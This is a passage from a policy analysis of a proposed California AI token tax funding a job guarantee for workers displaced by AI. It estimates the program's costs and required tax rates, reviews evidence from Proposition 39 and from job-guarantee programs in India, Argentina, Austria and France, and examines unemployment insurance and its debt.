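The choice of employer affects how fast the program could grow. The economist Dean Baker warned that a federal guarantee would leave the federal government overseeing a workforce more than five times its current size. Wray would avoid this by having thousands of local governments and nonprofits hire the workers, preferably by expanding projects that already work. He would exclude for-profit companies, because subsidizing their wages mostly pays for jobs that would exist anyway. Excluding them would complicate the grid work on Steyer's list, since private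 utilities such as Pacific Gas and Electric own most of California's grid.

Politicians also disagree about how long the jobs should last. A Senate bill would fund temporary jobs for the country's 2 million long-term unemployed (Brown, 2026, *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*), while Casar would give priority to permanent ones. A temporary job makes sense for someone whose occupation will recover, or who needs recent experience to get hired elsewhere, but it may only postpone unemployment by a year for a 58-year-old bookkeeper whose occupation is disappearing.

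Much of the wildfire work is in the mountains, while most office workers live around Los Angeles and San Francisco Bay. A guaranteed job four hours away would be of little use to a parent with children in school. The law would need to set a maximum commute, and some employer in each area would have to create jobs within that commute.

The state must also decide what happens when someone turns down an offer or does the job badly. Under Wray's strict but workable plan, managers could fire people for cause, workers could file grievances, and anyone fired would face conditions on returning. The program would pay only people who worked, but those who preferred not to join would keep their existing benefits. Pressley's 2024 text also protects those benefits, but has no rule for dismissal. Without one, supervisors could do little about a worker who stopped turning up. If the rule were too harsh,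 though, officials could cut the program's costs by firing people who had nowhere else to go.

### The cost of one job

The yearly cost of a job is the hourly wage multiplied by the hours worked, plus benefits, materials and supervision. Wray puts benefits at 25% of wages and other costs at 20%. A full-time year has 2,080 hours, so at Pressley's minimum wage the cost is:

$25 × 2,080 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.20) = $75,400

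California would also have to check who qualifies and match people with jobs, so $80,000 a year per job is a reasonable round figure. At that price, 100,000 jobs would cost $8 billion a year and 300,000 would cost $24 billion, almost a tenth of the state's General Fund budget.

Graded pay would cost more. In Paul, Darity and Hamilton's plan, the average wage is 32% above the minimum. With a $25 minimum, the same ratio gives an average of $33 an hour and a cost of about $100,000 per job. The state would then need $30 billion for 300,000 jobs.

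Construction jobs would cost even more. Wray's 20% for other costs suits care workers, who need little equipment, but builders need lumber, machinery and land. Suppose wages and benefits make up 40% of the cost of a housing project. Employing one builder at $25 an hour, or $65,000 a year with benefits, would then require $162,500 in total spending. The same $8 billion would pay for about 106,000 care jobs at Wray's ratios but only 49,000 construction jobs. The state could collect rent on the homes, but it would have to find the money to build them first.

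The builder would probably also earn more than $25. California requires contractors on publicly funded construction to pay "prevailing" wages, usually union rates, which are well above $25 for most trades. Wray concluded that workers in his own program, paid $15 an hour, could not build infrastructure in places with such rules, and suggested limited training or apprentice projects there instead. Steyer had close ties to unions and was unlikely to weaken the rules, so he would have had to pay much more for the building work on his list or make most of the guaranteed jobs something other than construction.

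The state would recover some of the money, because people with jobs pay taxes and use fewer public benefits. But a single worker earning $52,000 probably pays less than $2,000 a year in California income tax, so 100,000 of them would return less than $200 million of the $8 billion. They would pay much more to the federal government in income and payroll taxes.

### The tax rate that would cover it

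The token tax rate needed to pay for the jobs is their total cost divided by taxable AI sales. The table uses $80,000 per job and three levels of sales. The lowest, $14 billion, is the earlier estimate of California's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales. The middle level is three times that, to allow for sales the estimate leaves out, and the highest is based on sales growing tenfold.

| Jobs | Yearly cost | Rate on $14 billion | Rate on $42 billion | Rate on $140 billion |
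|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 | $2.2 billion | 16% | 5% | 2% |
| 100,000 | $8 billion | 57% | 19% | 6% |
| 300,000 | $24 billion | 171% | 57% | 17% |
| 800,000 | $64 billion | 457% | 152% | 46% |

The 28,000 jobs row uses the earlier estimate of California job cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2026. The 800,000 row is the number of people who would be unemployed if California's rate matched the national 4%. The state's actual rate is higher, so a guarantee for everyone out of work could cost more. Even the smallest program would require a 16% tax on today's estimated sales. Casar's bill starts at 3% of revenue or 2% of the value of tokens while unemployment is 5% or less. Gabriel Weinberg said DuckDuckGo was willing to pay 10%, according to Osmonbekov. Almost no one in the debate has proposed a rate near 57%.

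These rates are too low because they assume that customers would buy just as much AI after the tax. If California customers instead had a fixed $14 billion to spend on AI, including the tax, every dollar of tax would reduce AI companies' sales by a dollar. Raising $8 billion would leave the companies with $6 billion in sales, so the tax rate would have to be 133%. No rate could raise $24 billion, because customers would spend only $14 billion in total.

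The number of jobs needed also depends on how long people stay. If 28,000 people qualify each year, and half of them accept a job and stay for two years on average, the state needs 28,000 jobs at any one time. If they stay for ten years, it eventually needs 140,000. The private job market would affect the state's costs most through length of stay, because people would leave sooner if their job prospects improved and stay longer if automation did lasting damage to those prospects.

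If AI sales grow tenfold, a tax rate of about 6% would pay for 100,000 jobs. That is a plausible tax and a useful program, but it would be years away and would still fall short of "hundreds of thousands" of jobs.

Steyer also wanted voters to raise property taxes on commercial buildings, though he did not offer that money for the job guarantee. He said the increase would bring in up to $20 billion a year, according to KQED. That is almost 48 times the estimated yield of a 3% token tax and would pay for 250,000 jobs at $80,000 each. Schools, housing and the state's existing deficit would compete for the money.

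California has to pass a balanced budget each year, and a recession would increase claims just as its tax revenue fell. Most theorists avoid this problem by proposing a federal program. Wray would have Congress fund the program without a new tax and accept an increase in the federal deficit of up to 1.5% of GDP. He estimates that state budgets would improve by $53 billion a year because the federal government would pay the wages. Pressley's 2024 text likewise describes the federal government's capacity to fund such a commitment as "unique" compared with that of states.

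### Could an office worker do these jobs?

Most of the people most exposed to AI have desk jobs, while Steyer's projects mostly need workers for jobs away from a desk. Qualifying for one of these jobs could take weeks or years. California requires 160 hours of training for a certified nursing assistant, which takes four weeks full-time. A general electrician needs 8,000 hours of supervised experience for state certification, or about four years. Registered nurses need at least a two-year degree and a license, and public school teachers need a bachelor's degree and a credential.

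The job guarantee pilot bill before the U.S. Congress would fund up to eight weeks of paid training. That would cover a nursing assistant's training but only the first weeks of an electrician's apprenticeship. At $25 an hour, eight weeks of wages cost $8,000 per person, not including tuition. Casar would allow up to a fifth of his fund to go to training. A fifth of the $420 million from a 3% token tax is $84 million, which would cover those wages for 10,500 people but leave no money for tuition.

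An apprenticeship suits a job guarantee better than a classroom course does, because the apprentice earns a wage while learning. But an experienced electrician has to supervise each apprentice, so employers can't add 50,000 apprentices in a year. California would have to start expanding apprenticeship programs well before most of the displaced workers needed them.

Pay is a bigger obstacle for people who had well-paid jobs. An insurance claims adjuster who earned $85,000 would take a 39% cut to work for $52,000, while a call-center worker who earned $42,000 would get a 24% raise. The guarantee would appeal most to lower-paid office workers, and the adjuster would probably spend months looking for something better before accepting it. The Sling, a publication on competition policy, argues that people who lose jobs to AI need replacement jobs, "not just a paycheck," and calls for a massive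 federal jobs program that pays competitive wages. Matching the adjuster's old salary would cost about $123,000 a year at Wray's ratios, and the state would pay him far more than the nursing assistant working beside him.

Wray, one of the leading advocates of a job guarantee, wrote that even with one, the country would need separate retraining and compensation for skilled workers who lose their jobs to imports or robots. Many of the workers Steyer wants to help are in that group.

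Public offices could use some of these workers' existing skills. Tcherneva describes offices where one employee does the work of four. A former claims adjuster could learn in a few weeks to process building permits or benefit applications. But AI can already do much of that work, so the jobs that best fit displaced office workers are often the ones Steyer wanted to avoid creating.

### Replacing public workers, and being replaced by machines

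A county short of money could use guaranteed workers to replace its own. Suppose ten gardeners retire who each cost the county $90,000 a year with benefits. The county leaves their positions empty and asks the state for ten people from the jobs program. It saves $900,000, the state spends $800,000, and the parks have the same number of gardeners as before.

Pressley's 2024 text would require projects to create new jobs without displacing public employees. Paul, Darity and Hamilton would also protect people whom the employer would otherwise have hired for similar work. This is the right principle, but an inspector can't easily tell whether a county would otherwise have replaced gardeners who left. California could require each county to keep its own staffing at its average for the past three years. But a county that cut staff because of a real deficit would then have to turn away workers it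 didn't have to pay when it needed them most, so the state would probably grant exceptions, and counties would learn how to get them.

Tcherneva thinks a clear line between guaranteed jobs and ordinary public jobs is neither possible nor necessary. She wants the public sector to grow, and would pay prevailing wages where they apply. Paying prevailing wages removes much of a county's incentive to replace a gardener with a guaranteed worker, because both earn the same. It also removes the savings from a flat $25 wage, and the county would still save money by replacing the gardener if the state paid the new worker's wages.

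The campaign's claim that AI "cannot replace" these jobs is too strong. Clearing brush on a steep hillside or helping someone out of bed has been harder to automate than answering customer emails, and many patients will want a human caregiver even if a machine could do the work. But AI could still do parts of these jobs. If software writes a social worker's case notes and schedules her visits, an agency may need fewer social workers for the same number of families. Robots could also take over some of the lifting, digging and inspection in construction and grid work.

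Casar's bill deals with this by requiring grant winners to hire people for jobs whose main duties a human being performs, according to PRIA. A state guarantee could include the same rule, and under Minsky's principle the jobs would not have to be profitable to continue. But keeping them could become expensive. If a machine could clear as much brush as one worker for $30,000 a year, employing the worker at $80,000 would cost the state an extra $50,000 that could otherwise pay for care no machine was providing.

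## What earlier job guarantees and tax-funded job schemes achieved

In November 2012, California voters approved Proposition 39, which closed a corporate tax break and set aside about half the revenue for clean-energy work, mostly in schools. Tom Steyer co-chaired the campaign and gave it $29.6 million, according to his website. The measure paid for jobs but didn't guarantee them, so it is a precedent for his token tax and list of projects, but not for the guarantee. The evidence on job guarantees comes mostly from India, Argentina, Austria and France.

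### Proposition 39

Before 2013, a company that did business in several states could choose between two formulas to calculate how much of its profit California taxed. One used only the location of its sales, and the other also used the location of its property and employees. Suppose a company had $100 million in profit and made a fifth of its sales in California, but had no property or employees there. Under the first formula, California taxed $20 million of the profit. Under the second, in which sales counted for half, it taxed $10 million. Proposition 39 made nearly all such companies use the first formula.

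The change would raise about $1 billion a year, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Hearing Concerning Propositions 30, 31, 38, and 39* (2012), and $500 million to $550 million of that would go to clean energy in each of the first five years. Legislators promised more than 11,000 jobs a year. Supporters often cited 40,000 jobs, a figure that IVN's *Legislative Analyst Office Findings on Proposition 39* (2012) traced to a 2010 state report. That report used data on the 2001 economy to estimate how many jobs the tax formula itself might eventually create, and the estimate did not include jobs from energy projects.

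The clean-energy programs received about $2.1 billion over five years, 17% to 25% less than forecast. The budget lines in the California Citizens Oversight Board's *Proposition 39 Clean Energy Jobs Act Report to the Legislature* (2022) add up to between $353 million and $464 million a year. A state budget analyst told the Associated Press that most companies had probably adapted to limit their taxes. AI companies would have at least as much room to adapt to a token tax, and California would have to forecast revenue from an industry with a much shorter history.

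In August 2015, an Associated Press investigation reported that the measure had created only 1,700 jobs in three years (CBS News, *California Tax Measure To Create Green Jobs Falling Far Short Of Expectations*). More than half of the $297 million given to schools had gone to consultants and energy auditors, and the board meant to oversee the program had never met. Steyer and the state senate leader, Kevin de León, replied that it was "irresponsible" to judge a multi-year program so early (Clough, 2015, *Prop 39 chairs de León and Steyer*).

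The state received its first project plans from schools in February 2014, 15 months after the election. Schools had completed only 17 projects by the end of 2015, but 1,504 by June 2021, and the board estimated that each dollar invested would save $1.30 in energy costs. Someone who lost a job the month after the election would have waited years for most of this work to start.

The final estimate was 19,812 jobs, whereas 11,000 a year for five years would have been 55,000. Only 8,702 were direct jobs, such as electricians installing lights. Another 3,811 were at suppliers, and 7,299 were in shops, restaurants and other businesses where the workers spent their pay.

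*Proposition 39 Job Creation & Quality, 2014–2017* (Zabin, Duncan and Paul, 2018) estimated that the program produced 5.9 direct jobs per $1 million. Nobody counted the workers. The estimate came from entering the value of approved grants into a standard economic model, which assumes a fixed number of jobs for each dollar spent in an industry. Such models normally treat the jobs as additional, as if the electricians hired would otherwise have had no work. But California's unemployment rate fell steadily over those years, so many of them would probably have found other jobs.

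At 5.9 jobs per $1 million, each direct job cost about $170,000, close to the $162,500 in the earlier example of a builder on a housing project. If the whole $420 million from a 3% token tax went to similar work, it would support about 2,500 direct jobs a year.

The jobs paid well and came with health and retirement benefits. Zabin and colleagues used payroll records to find hourly wages, which ranged from $36.32 for laborers to $48.22 for electricians. Apprentices worked about 18% of the hours. But contractors could hire whomever they liked, and the program reserved no places for unemployed people. It came closest to helping them through construction courses for disadvantaged job seekers. On a budget of about $15 million, nearly 2,100 people completed a course and 1,660 went on to an apprenticeship, a job or further study.

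Creating jobs competed with two other goals, saving energy and buying electric school buses. Schools had to save at least $1.05 in energy for every dollar they spent, so many chose new lighting, which takes less labor than replacing a heating system. When schools left $114.5 million unclaimed, the legislature spent $75 million of it on 236 electric school buses. Lion Electric, a Quebec manufacturer, won the bids for five of the six bus types.

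The earmark also ended after five years, though companies still pay tax under the stricter formula. After June 2018 the legislature had to approve any further money for the program each year, and according to the Citizens Oversight Board it approved none. This would be a serious problem for a job guarantee, because people would still be working in the jobs when the earmark ended.

### India's rural guarantee

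India has run the world's largest job guarantee since 2006. Under a 2005 law, every rural household could claim at least 100 days a year of unskilled manual work, such as digging ponds and building roads. If officials didn't provide work within 15 days, the state government owed the applicant an unemployment allowance. The central government paid all the wages and most of the cost of materials.

In the year to March 2024, about 60 million households worked an average of 50 days each under MNREGA, according to Ideas for India's *A short history of MNREGA*. That was about 2% of all employment in India. If Steyer had created 300,000 jobs, they would have employed about 1.5% of California's labor force, so the two programs would have been roughly similar in size relative to their economies.

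India spent 1.25 trillion rupees on the program in 2024–25, according to Business Standard. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, counted 2.9 billion days of work that year, so each day cost about 430 rupees, or $5. A California job at $80,000 a year would cost more than $300 per working day.

The law promised 100 days of work, but only about 5 million of the 60 million households reached the full 100 in 2023–24. Sukhtankar (2016) reviewed ten years of research in *India's National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme* and concluded that "guarantee" was the wrong word, because officials rationed the work. The program's performance also varied greatly between states. A legal right to a job means little when the office responsible for providing it lacks money or staff. The unemployment allowance was meant to prevent this, but states had to pay it from their own budgets,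 which gave them a reason to avoid recording that they had turned someone away.

The best study of the program, *General equilibrium effects of (improving) public employment programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2023), measured the effect of running it better. The state government of Andhra Pradesh introduced biometric payment cards that got wages to workers faster and made the wages harder to steal. It chose at random which subdistricts got the cards first, and the study compared these with the rest. The reform raised the earnings of households in the program by 14% and cut poverty by 26%. Both groups of subdistricts had the program, so these figures show the effect of improving a job guarantee rather than introducing one.

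Of every 100 rupees that households gained, 86 came from outside the program, mostly because private employers paid more and hired more people. Economists usually expect higher wages to reduce hiring. Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the increase largely to employers' power over wages. If one landowner is the main employer in a village, he can pay workers less than their work is worth to him because they have few other places to work. Once they have a dependable alternative, he has to raise the wage, and more people are then willing to work for him. In line with this, employment grew more in villages where fewer people owned the land.

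Other studies also find that wages rose, but they disagree on who gained. Zimmermann (2012) compared districts just above and just below the cutoff for getting the program early. Private wages rose substantially for women but not for men, mainly in the busiest farming season, and she found little sign that private jobs disappeared. Sukhtankar's review also reports that older children's schooling got worse, probably because some of them took over work that their parents had left.

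The closest urban test was in Addis Ababa, where Ethiopia introduced public works for poor residents in randomly chosen neighborhoods. *Urban Public Works in Spatial Equilibrium* (2021) found that people in the program did less private work, and estimated that the resulting shortage of workers would raise private wages by 18.6% once the program covered the whole city. That would help poor workers but be worse for their employers than the result in Andhra Pradesh, where private employment grew.

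### India puts a cap on the promise

In December 2025 India replaced the law with one that raises the guarantee from 100 to 125 days of work a year. The new law took effect on July 1, 2026. It sets a minimum wage of 300 rupees a day, and the average is now 327 rupees (less than $4), according to *VB-G RAM G Act Takes Effect Nationwide with 10% Wage Hike* (2026).

But the new law makes the promise harder to keep. Most states must now pay 40% of the cost, including wages. The central government sets each state's allocation in advance, and a state that spends more pays all of the excess, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)*. Under the old law, extra claims cost a state little. The News Minute's *What changes as VB-G RAM G replaces MGNREGA* reported that at least three states have formally objected, two of them run by the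 national ruling party.

The government argues that open-ended funding made budgets unpredictable and that too much money went missing. It expects the program to cost 1.51 trillion rupees a year, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Viksit Bharat* (2025). The government is counting on most people not claiming all the work the law promises them. If 60 million households all asked for their full 125 days, the budget would come to about 200 rupees per day of work, which wouldn't cover the minimum wage, even without the cost of materials.

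Participation was falling even before the change. The average household worked 43 days in 2025–26, down from 50 the year before, and the number of households that reached 100 days fell by about 40%, according to LibTech India (2026).

The new law also pauses the work for up to 60 days a year around sowing and harvest. The press office lists the "prevention of wage inflation" among the benefits for farmers. Zimmermann found that the guarantee raised women's wages most during those seasons, so the pause will probably reduce the program's benefit to workers who never joined it. Employers in California would have a similar reason to lobby for limits if a guarantee forced them to pay more.

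### Argentina, Austria and France

The other three programs paid more per job than India's and reached far fewer people. The table includes India for comparison.

| | India | Argentina | Marienthal, Austria | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could join | Any rural household with an adult willing to do manual work | Unemployed heads of household with children | Residents out of work for at least a year | Residents of chosen areas out of work for at least a year |
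| Typical work | Ponds, roads, irrigation | Community kitchens, small building projects | Carpentry, gardening, renovation | Recycling, repairs, local shops |
| Pay | About 327 rupees a day | 150 pesos a month, then about $50 | Union-agreed minimum wages | National minimum wage |
| Participants | 60 million households | About 2 million people | A little over 100 people | More than 3,000 people by 2024 |
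| Public cost | About $5 a day | About $600 a year, plus materials | About €30,000 a year | About €22,000 a year |

Argentina's Jefes program is the best example of a job scheme that grew quickly. The economy collapsed at the end of 2001, and within about a year and a half the government had enrolled roughly 2 million people, mostly women. They had to do at least 20 hours of community work, training or schooling a week. The government closed enrollment in May 2002, so the program was not a full guarantee, and people who lost their jobs later had no right to join.

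The economists Emanuela Galasso and Martin Ravallion compared participants with similar people who had applied but did not yet have a place. They estimated that the program reduced unemployment by about 2.5 percentage points, and that without it about one in ten participants would have fallen into extreme poverty. Roughly half of the participants had not been looking for work before, so the program cut unemployment by much less than the number of people it enrolled. Local officials also let in many people who did not meet the rules. A program that has to enroll millions of people in months can't check each case carefully, which favors a simple eligibility test for people who lose work to AI.

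Argentina did worse at moving participants into other jobs. In a later study, Iturriza, Bedi and Sparrow found that participants were less likely to move into a job than similar people outside the program. Taking a regular job meant giving up the payment, while informal work was easier to combine with it. The payment stayed at 150 pesos while prices and the minimum wage rose, so it became less attractive. The currency's collapse made it hard to separate the program's effect on private wages from other influences.

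In a famous study from the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel described what happened to Marienthal, a factory settlement near Vienna, after its textile mill closed. People had more free time but did less with it, and even borrowed fewer library books. In October 2020 the regional employment service chose Marienthal to test a job guarantee. Everyone who had been out of work for a year could take a preparatory course of about eight weeks and then a job, either with a subsidized private employer or in a new nonprofit workshop. Nobody lost benefits by refusing.

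Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, economists at Oxford, evaluated the pilot in three ways. They randomly assigned 62 people to start either immediately or a few months later and compared the two groups. They also compared participants with unemployed people in similar towns, and the whole town with a weighted average of other towns. Participants had higher incomes and more security. They also reported more social contact, a clearer daily routine and a stronger sense that other people valued them. Long-term unemployment in the town nearly disappeared. Kasy and Lehner found no improvement in physical health.

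The effects on wellbeing are convincing because three different comparisons found them, but 62 people in one town is a small sample, and the pilot was far too small to affect private wages. Its favorable cost comparison also does not apply to California. The employment service expected a participant to cost about as much as an unemployed person, because Austria pays long-term benefits and loses taxes and social contributions when people don't work. California pays unemployed workers at most $450 a week, normally for up to 26 weeks, or $11,700 in total. A public job at $80,000 would cost the state far more than leaving the person unemployed.

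France began a larger version in 2017, called "zero long-term unemployment territories," in ten areas. Nonprofit companies set up for the purpose offer permanent contracts at the minimum wage and let people choose their hours. Local committees try to keep the work from competing with existing businesses or public services. This protects local firms but leaves the nonprofits with activities that earn little, such as sorting textiles for reuse.

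A committee of researchers appointed by the French labor ministry found that participants' finances, confidence and living conditions improved. Government inspectors were more critical of the cost. Many of the people hired had not been receiving much in benefits, so the savings fell short of supporters' expectation that the jobs would pay for themselves. Some residents also had to wait for a place because the nonprofits could not create work fast enough. The French state funded the jobs that existed but did not give residents a right to sue for one.

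### Subsidized jobs in the United States

The United States has tried a real job guarantee once, for teenagers. From 1978 to 1981, a federal program offered a minimum-wage job to every 16- to 19-year-old from a poor family in 17 areas if they stayed in or returned to school. About 76,000 took a job. The research organization MDRC compared some of these areas with similar ones elsewhere and found that employment rose sharply, especially among Black teenagers, but that the program did not get more teenagers to finish school. Officials were able to find that many jobs on demand, though part-time work for a teenager is much easier to arrange than a career for a laid-off professional.

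Congress also funded public jobs for adults in the 1970s, and about 750,000 people held them at the peak in 1978. Cities often used the money for workers they would have hired anyway. Researchers who visited the programs estimated that these workers held about a fifth of the jobs, and some statistical studies gave much higher estimates. This problem, which also arose with the county gardeners in the earlier example, helped turn Congress against the program.

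More recent programs usually pay a disadvantaged worker's wages for a few months, in the hope that an employer will then keep them. In 2020 MDRC reviewed randomized trials of 13 such programs. Most raised employment a great deal while the subsidy lasted, but in most the gain shrank or disappeared soon afterward, though a few did better. The participants included people leaving prison, parents who owed child support, and welfare recipients, many of whom had hardly worked in the year before.

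A program during the Great Recession looks more like what California might need. States used federal money in 2009 and 2010 to place about 260,000 people in subsidized jobs, many with private companies. The Economic Mobility Corporation found that participants in Florida earned about $4,000 more in the year after the program than in the year before it, while similar applicants who didn't get a place gained $1,500. The $2,500 difference is encouraging, but officials did not assign places at random, and employers may have picked the applicants most likely to succeed.

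The fading effects suggest that many people in temporary jobs would be unemployed again when the jobs ended. The fading matters less if the jobs are permanent, but the state would then have to pay for them indefinitely.

### Training for a particular industry

Steyer also wanted to invest in apprenticeships and training. The most successful training programs choose an industry that is hiring, design the course with employers, and help trainees with costs such as transport and child care. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed four sets of randomized trials of these "sectoral" programs in a 2022 article and found that the programs raised earnings by roughly 12% to 34%, or $3,000 to $8,500 for someone earning $25,000 a year. The gains lasted for years in several of the programs.

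However, the programs are selective. Some tested applicants' basic skills and motivation and enrolled only about one in five. A job guarantee could not turn people away like this. Some of the most successful programs trained people for entry-level technology and office jobs, such as computer support, which are now among the jobs most exposed to AI. The same method could work for training electricians or nurses, but a state that copied the old courses would risk training people for jobs that are disappearing.

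General training has a weaker record. A large federal trial gave some job seekers only a career counselor's help and offered others that help plus money for a course of their choice. Over the next two and a half years, the money for courses did not raise earnings. Employers had no part in choosing the courses, which is probably one reason general training has done worse.

The most relevant study for Steyer's plan followed displaced workers in Washington State who enrolled in community colleges in the early 1990s. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan estimated that a year of study raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. Technical courses raised earnings much more than others. At those rates, a claims adjuster who could otherwise earn $60,000 would gain about $5,400 to $7,800 a year, which wouldn't restore a previous salary of $85,000. The true effect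 could be smaller, because the workers who chose to enroll may have been more determined than those who didn't.

### Applying the results to mid-career workers

None of these job programs tested a guarantee on mid-career professionals. Most participants were poor, had been out of work for a long time, or had little work experience. The guaranteed job paid more than any other work available to an Indian farm laborer or an Austrian who had been unemployed for years, but it would pay many office workers less than other jobs they could get.

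Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan also studied Pennsylvania workers who lost long-held jobs in the early 1980s, and found that they still earned about 25% less six years later. If the adjuster's pay fell by the same share, he would earn about $64,000, more than the $52,000 from a guaranteed job at $25 an hour. The evidence from abroad applies better to the call-center worker, for whom the guaranteed job would be a raise. It would apply to the adjuster too if AI caused far deeper or more lasting losses than factory closures did.

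Steyer's plan is unlikely to raise private-sector wages as the Andhra Pradesh program did. Nearly any rural worker there could leave a private job for the program, while Steyer limited his guarantee to people affected by AI. A guarantee open to everyone might raise pay in California towns with one dominant employer, such as a hospital or a packing plant. It would have less effect on pay in Los Angeles, where workers can choose among thousands of employers.

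Supporters have good evidence that a guarantee can work. Argentina enrolled 2 million people during an economic collapse, India has provided work to tens of millions of households every year for two decades, and private employment did not shrink in the best Indian study. In Marienthal, where participation was voluntary, people wanted the jobs and were happier in them. The gain in wellbeing is the result most likely to apply to professionals, since a laid-off accountant loses her routine and her colleagues as well as her pay.

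Skeptics can reply that the large programs kept their costs down by paying very little and restricting access to work. India limited the days of work, Argentina closed enrollment, and the two programs that paid European minimum wages have together employed a few thousand people. Steyer promised good pay for an unlimited number of people, and no government has provided both. His own earlier measure delivered fewer than half the promised jobs, even counting the shop and restaurant jobs estimated by the model, and it did not guarantee any particular person a job.

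The skeptics are more convincing when they doubt that California could quickly provide hundreds of thousands of good jobs, but their case against a smaller program for people who have already failed to find work is much weaker. Someone who has been looking for a year has more in common with the residents of Marienthal than with a professional in the first month after a layoff, whatever their old salary was. That strengthens the case for a waiting period before the guaranteed job, with income support in the first months and training for jobs that employers are trying to fill.

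## Unemployment insurance and the proposed worker protection agency

California's unemployment insurance already supports people in the first months after a layoff. Tom Steyer's May plan includes one sentence promising to expand it, but his campaign never specified whether he would pay people more, pay them for longer or cover more people. These changes would help different people, and their costs differ by more than a billion dollars a year.

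### Who pays and who gets what

Employers pay for the insurance through a payroll tax, and the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) pays the benefits. The tax applies, according to EDD's *Quick Statistics*, only to the first $7,000 of each employee's yearly wages, which is the lowest ceiling federal law allows. Bloomberg Law's *California EDD Issues Updated Information on Contribution, Withholding Rates* (2025) reported that the 2026 rates run from 1.5% to 6.2%. Employers whose former workers claim more benefits generally pay higher rates. The tax comes to between $105 and $434 a year per worker, whether the worker earns $35,000 or $200,000.

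A person who loses a job gets about half of their former pay, up to $450 a week, normally for up to 26 weeks. The maximum has not risen since 2005. Anyone who earned more than about $46,800 a year is limited to that maximum, so the insurance replaces a smaller share of pay for better-paid office workers. The table applies these rules to people from the earlier examples.

| Person | Former weekly pay | Weekly benefit | Share of pay replaced | Total over 26 weeks |
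|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-center worker, $42,000 a year | $808 | $404 | 50% | $10,500 |
| Claims adjuster, $85,000 a year | $1,635 | $450 | 28% | $11,700 |
| Freelance illustrator, $60,000 a year | $1,154 | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| Graduate who was never hired | None | $0 | None | $0 |

In six months the adjuster would lose $42,500 in pay and collect $11,700 in unemployment benefits. A guaranteed job at $25 an hour would pay him $1,000 a week, more than twice the maximum benefit. If California made people wait six months for a guaranteed job, many would have little besides unemployment benefits to live on.

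The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) calls the loss of health insurance the main obstacle to any long-term program for the unemployed. A laid-off worker can usually stay on the employer's plan, but has to pay the employer's share of the premium too. The average family premium was almost $27,000 in 2025, or about $2,250 a month, which is more than the maximum unemployment benefit of about $1,950 a month. Some families would qualify for Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance for people on low incomes, or for a subsidized private plan. Edwards also suggests letting people choose public employment instead of unemployment benefits, which would make unemployment insurance a way into something like a job guarantee.

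The illustrator gets no benefits because self-employed people are outside the system, and the graduate gets none because he has no earnings to base a benefit on. People who quit are usually excluded too. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites a federal finding that almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed people did not apply in 2022, and attributes this to confusing rules and a complicated application. In September 2025, EDD paid for 1.39 million weeks of unemployment, or roughly 320,000 people at a time, while even at the national unemployment rate California would have about 800,000 people out of work.

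### The $22 billion debt

California started borrowing from the federal government in 2020 to keep paying benefits, and owed $17.8 billion by the end of that year. EDD expects the debt to reach $22 billion at the end of 2026 and fall to $21.4 billion a year later, according to *UI Fund Debt Projected to Reach $22 Billion* (2026) by CalTax, a taxpayers' association with many business members. Only two states still had such loans at the start of 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026* (2026).

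The debt began during the pandemic and has lasted because benefits still exceed payroll tax receipts. The gap was $1.3 billion in 2023, with no recession, and state officials expected it to be $1.7 billion in 2024, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes*. Employers have been on the highest schedule of tax rates since 2004, and EDD expects them to stay there, so the state can't collect much more without changing the law.

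Federal law makes employers repay the loan if the state doesn't. They normally pay a federal unemployment tax of 0.6% on the same $7,000, or $42 per worker. The rate rises by 0.3 percentage points, or $21, for each further year the debt is outstanding. California employers' rate for 2026 is 1.8%, or $126, according to the American Staffing Association's *Is There Another UI Cost Reduction Waiver in California’s Future?*. By CalTax's figures, employers had paid about $2.4 billion in extra tax by the end of 2025. CalTax gives the amount paid as $5.97 billion, but that includes EDD's projections for 2026 and 2027.

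California's General Fund pays the interest on the state's unemployment insurance debt, and the state budgeted $593 million for it in 2025–26. A 3% token tax might raise $420 million, which would not cover that year's interest, let alone higher benefits.

### What an expansion would cost

Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* is more detailed than Steyer's sentence on unemployment insurance. It calls for a national minimum benefit, wider eligibility, longer benefits during periods of disruption, and triggers that expand support automatically when layoffs rise. California could adopt most of these measures itself, and the cost would depend heavily on which ones it chose.

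| Change | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay more | $100 more a week for everyone, at the 2025 number of claims | $1.8 billion |
| Pay for longer | 26 extra weeks at $450 for 28,000 people a year who lose jobs to AI | $330 million |
| Cover more people | 20 weeks at $377, the average benefit, for 100,000 freelancers | $750 million |

A 3% token tax would pay only for the extra weeks of benefits. Those weeks would cost little because most unemployed people wouldn't get them, but officials would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused. The extra weeks also wouldn't help the adjuster pay his mortgage in the first month. To replace half of his pay, the state would have to raise the maximum weekly benefit to $817.

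The obvious way to pay for more is to tax more of each salary. In December 2024, the Legislative Analyst's Office recommended raising the ceiling on taxable wages from $7,000 to $46,800, the salary at which a worker reaches the maximum benefit. California has roughly 18 million payroll jobs, so the $1.8 billion would cost employers an average of about $100 per job. Most could afford that, but a higher payroll tax would slightly strengthen the incentive to replace people with AI. A token tax would avoid this. It would also have suited unemployment insurance better than the job guarantee, because California's constitution exempts payments from the unemployment fund from the state spending limit, while wages for guaranteed jobs would count toward it.

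### Transition and wage insurance

Insurance can also help people after they find work. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, a 2026 article for the Brookings Institution, the economist Robert Litan estimated the cost of a new form of insurance against disruption from AI. In 2001, he and Lori Kletzer had proposed wage insurance for displaced workers, whatever the cause of their layoffs. It would begin when a worker took a lower-paid job, cover half of the drop in pay up to $10,000 a year, and end two years after the layoff. Because payments would start only when people were working again, they would have a reason to accept a job sooner.

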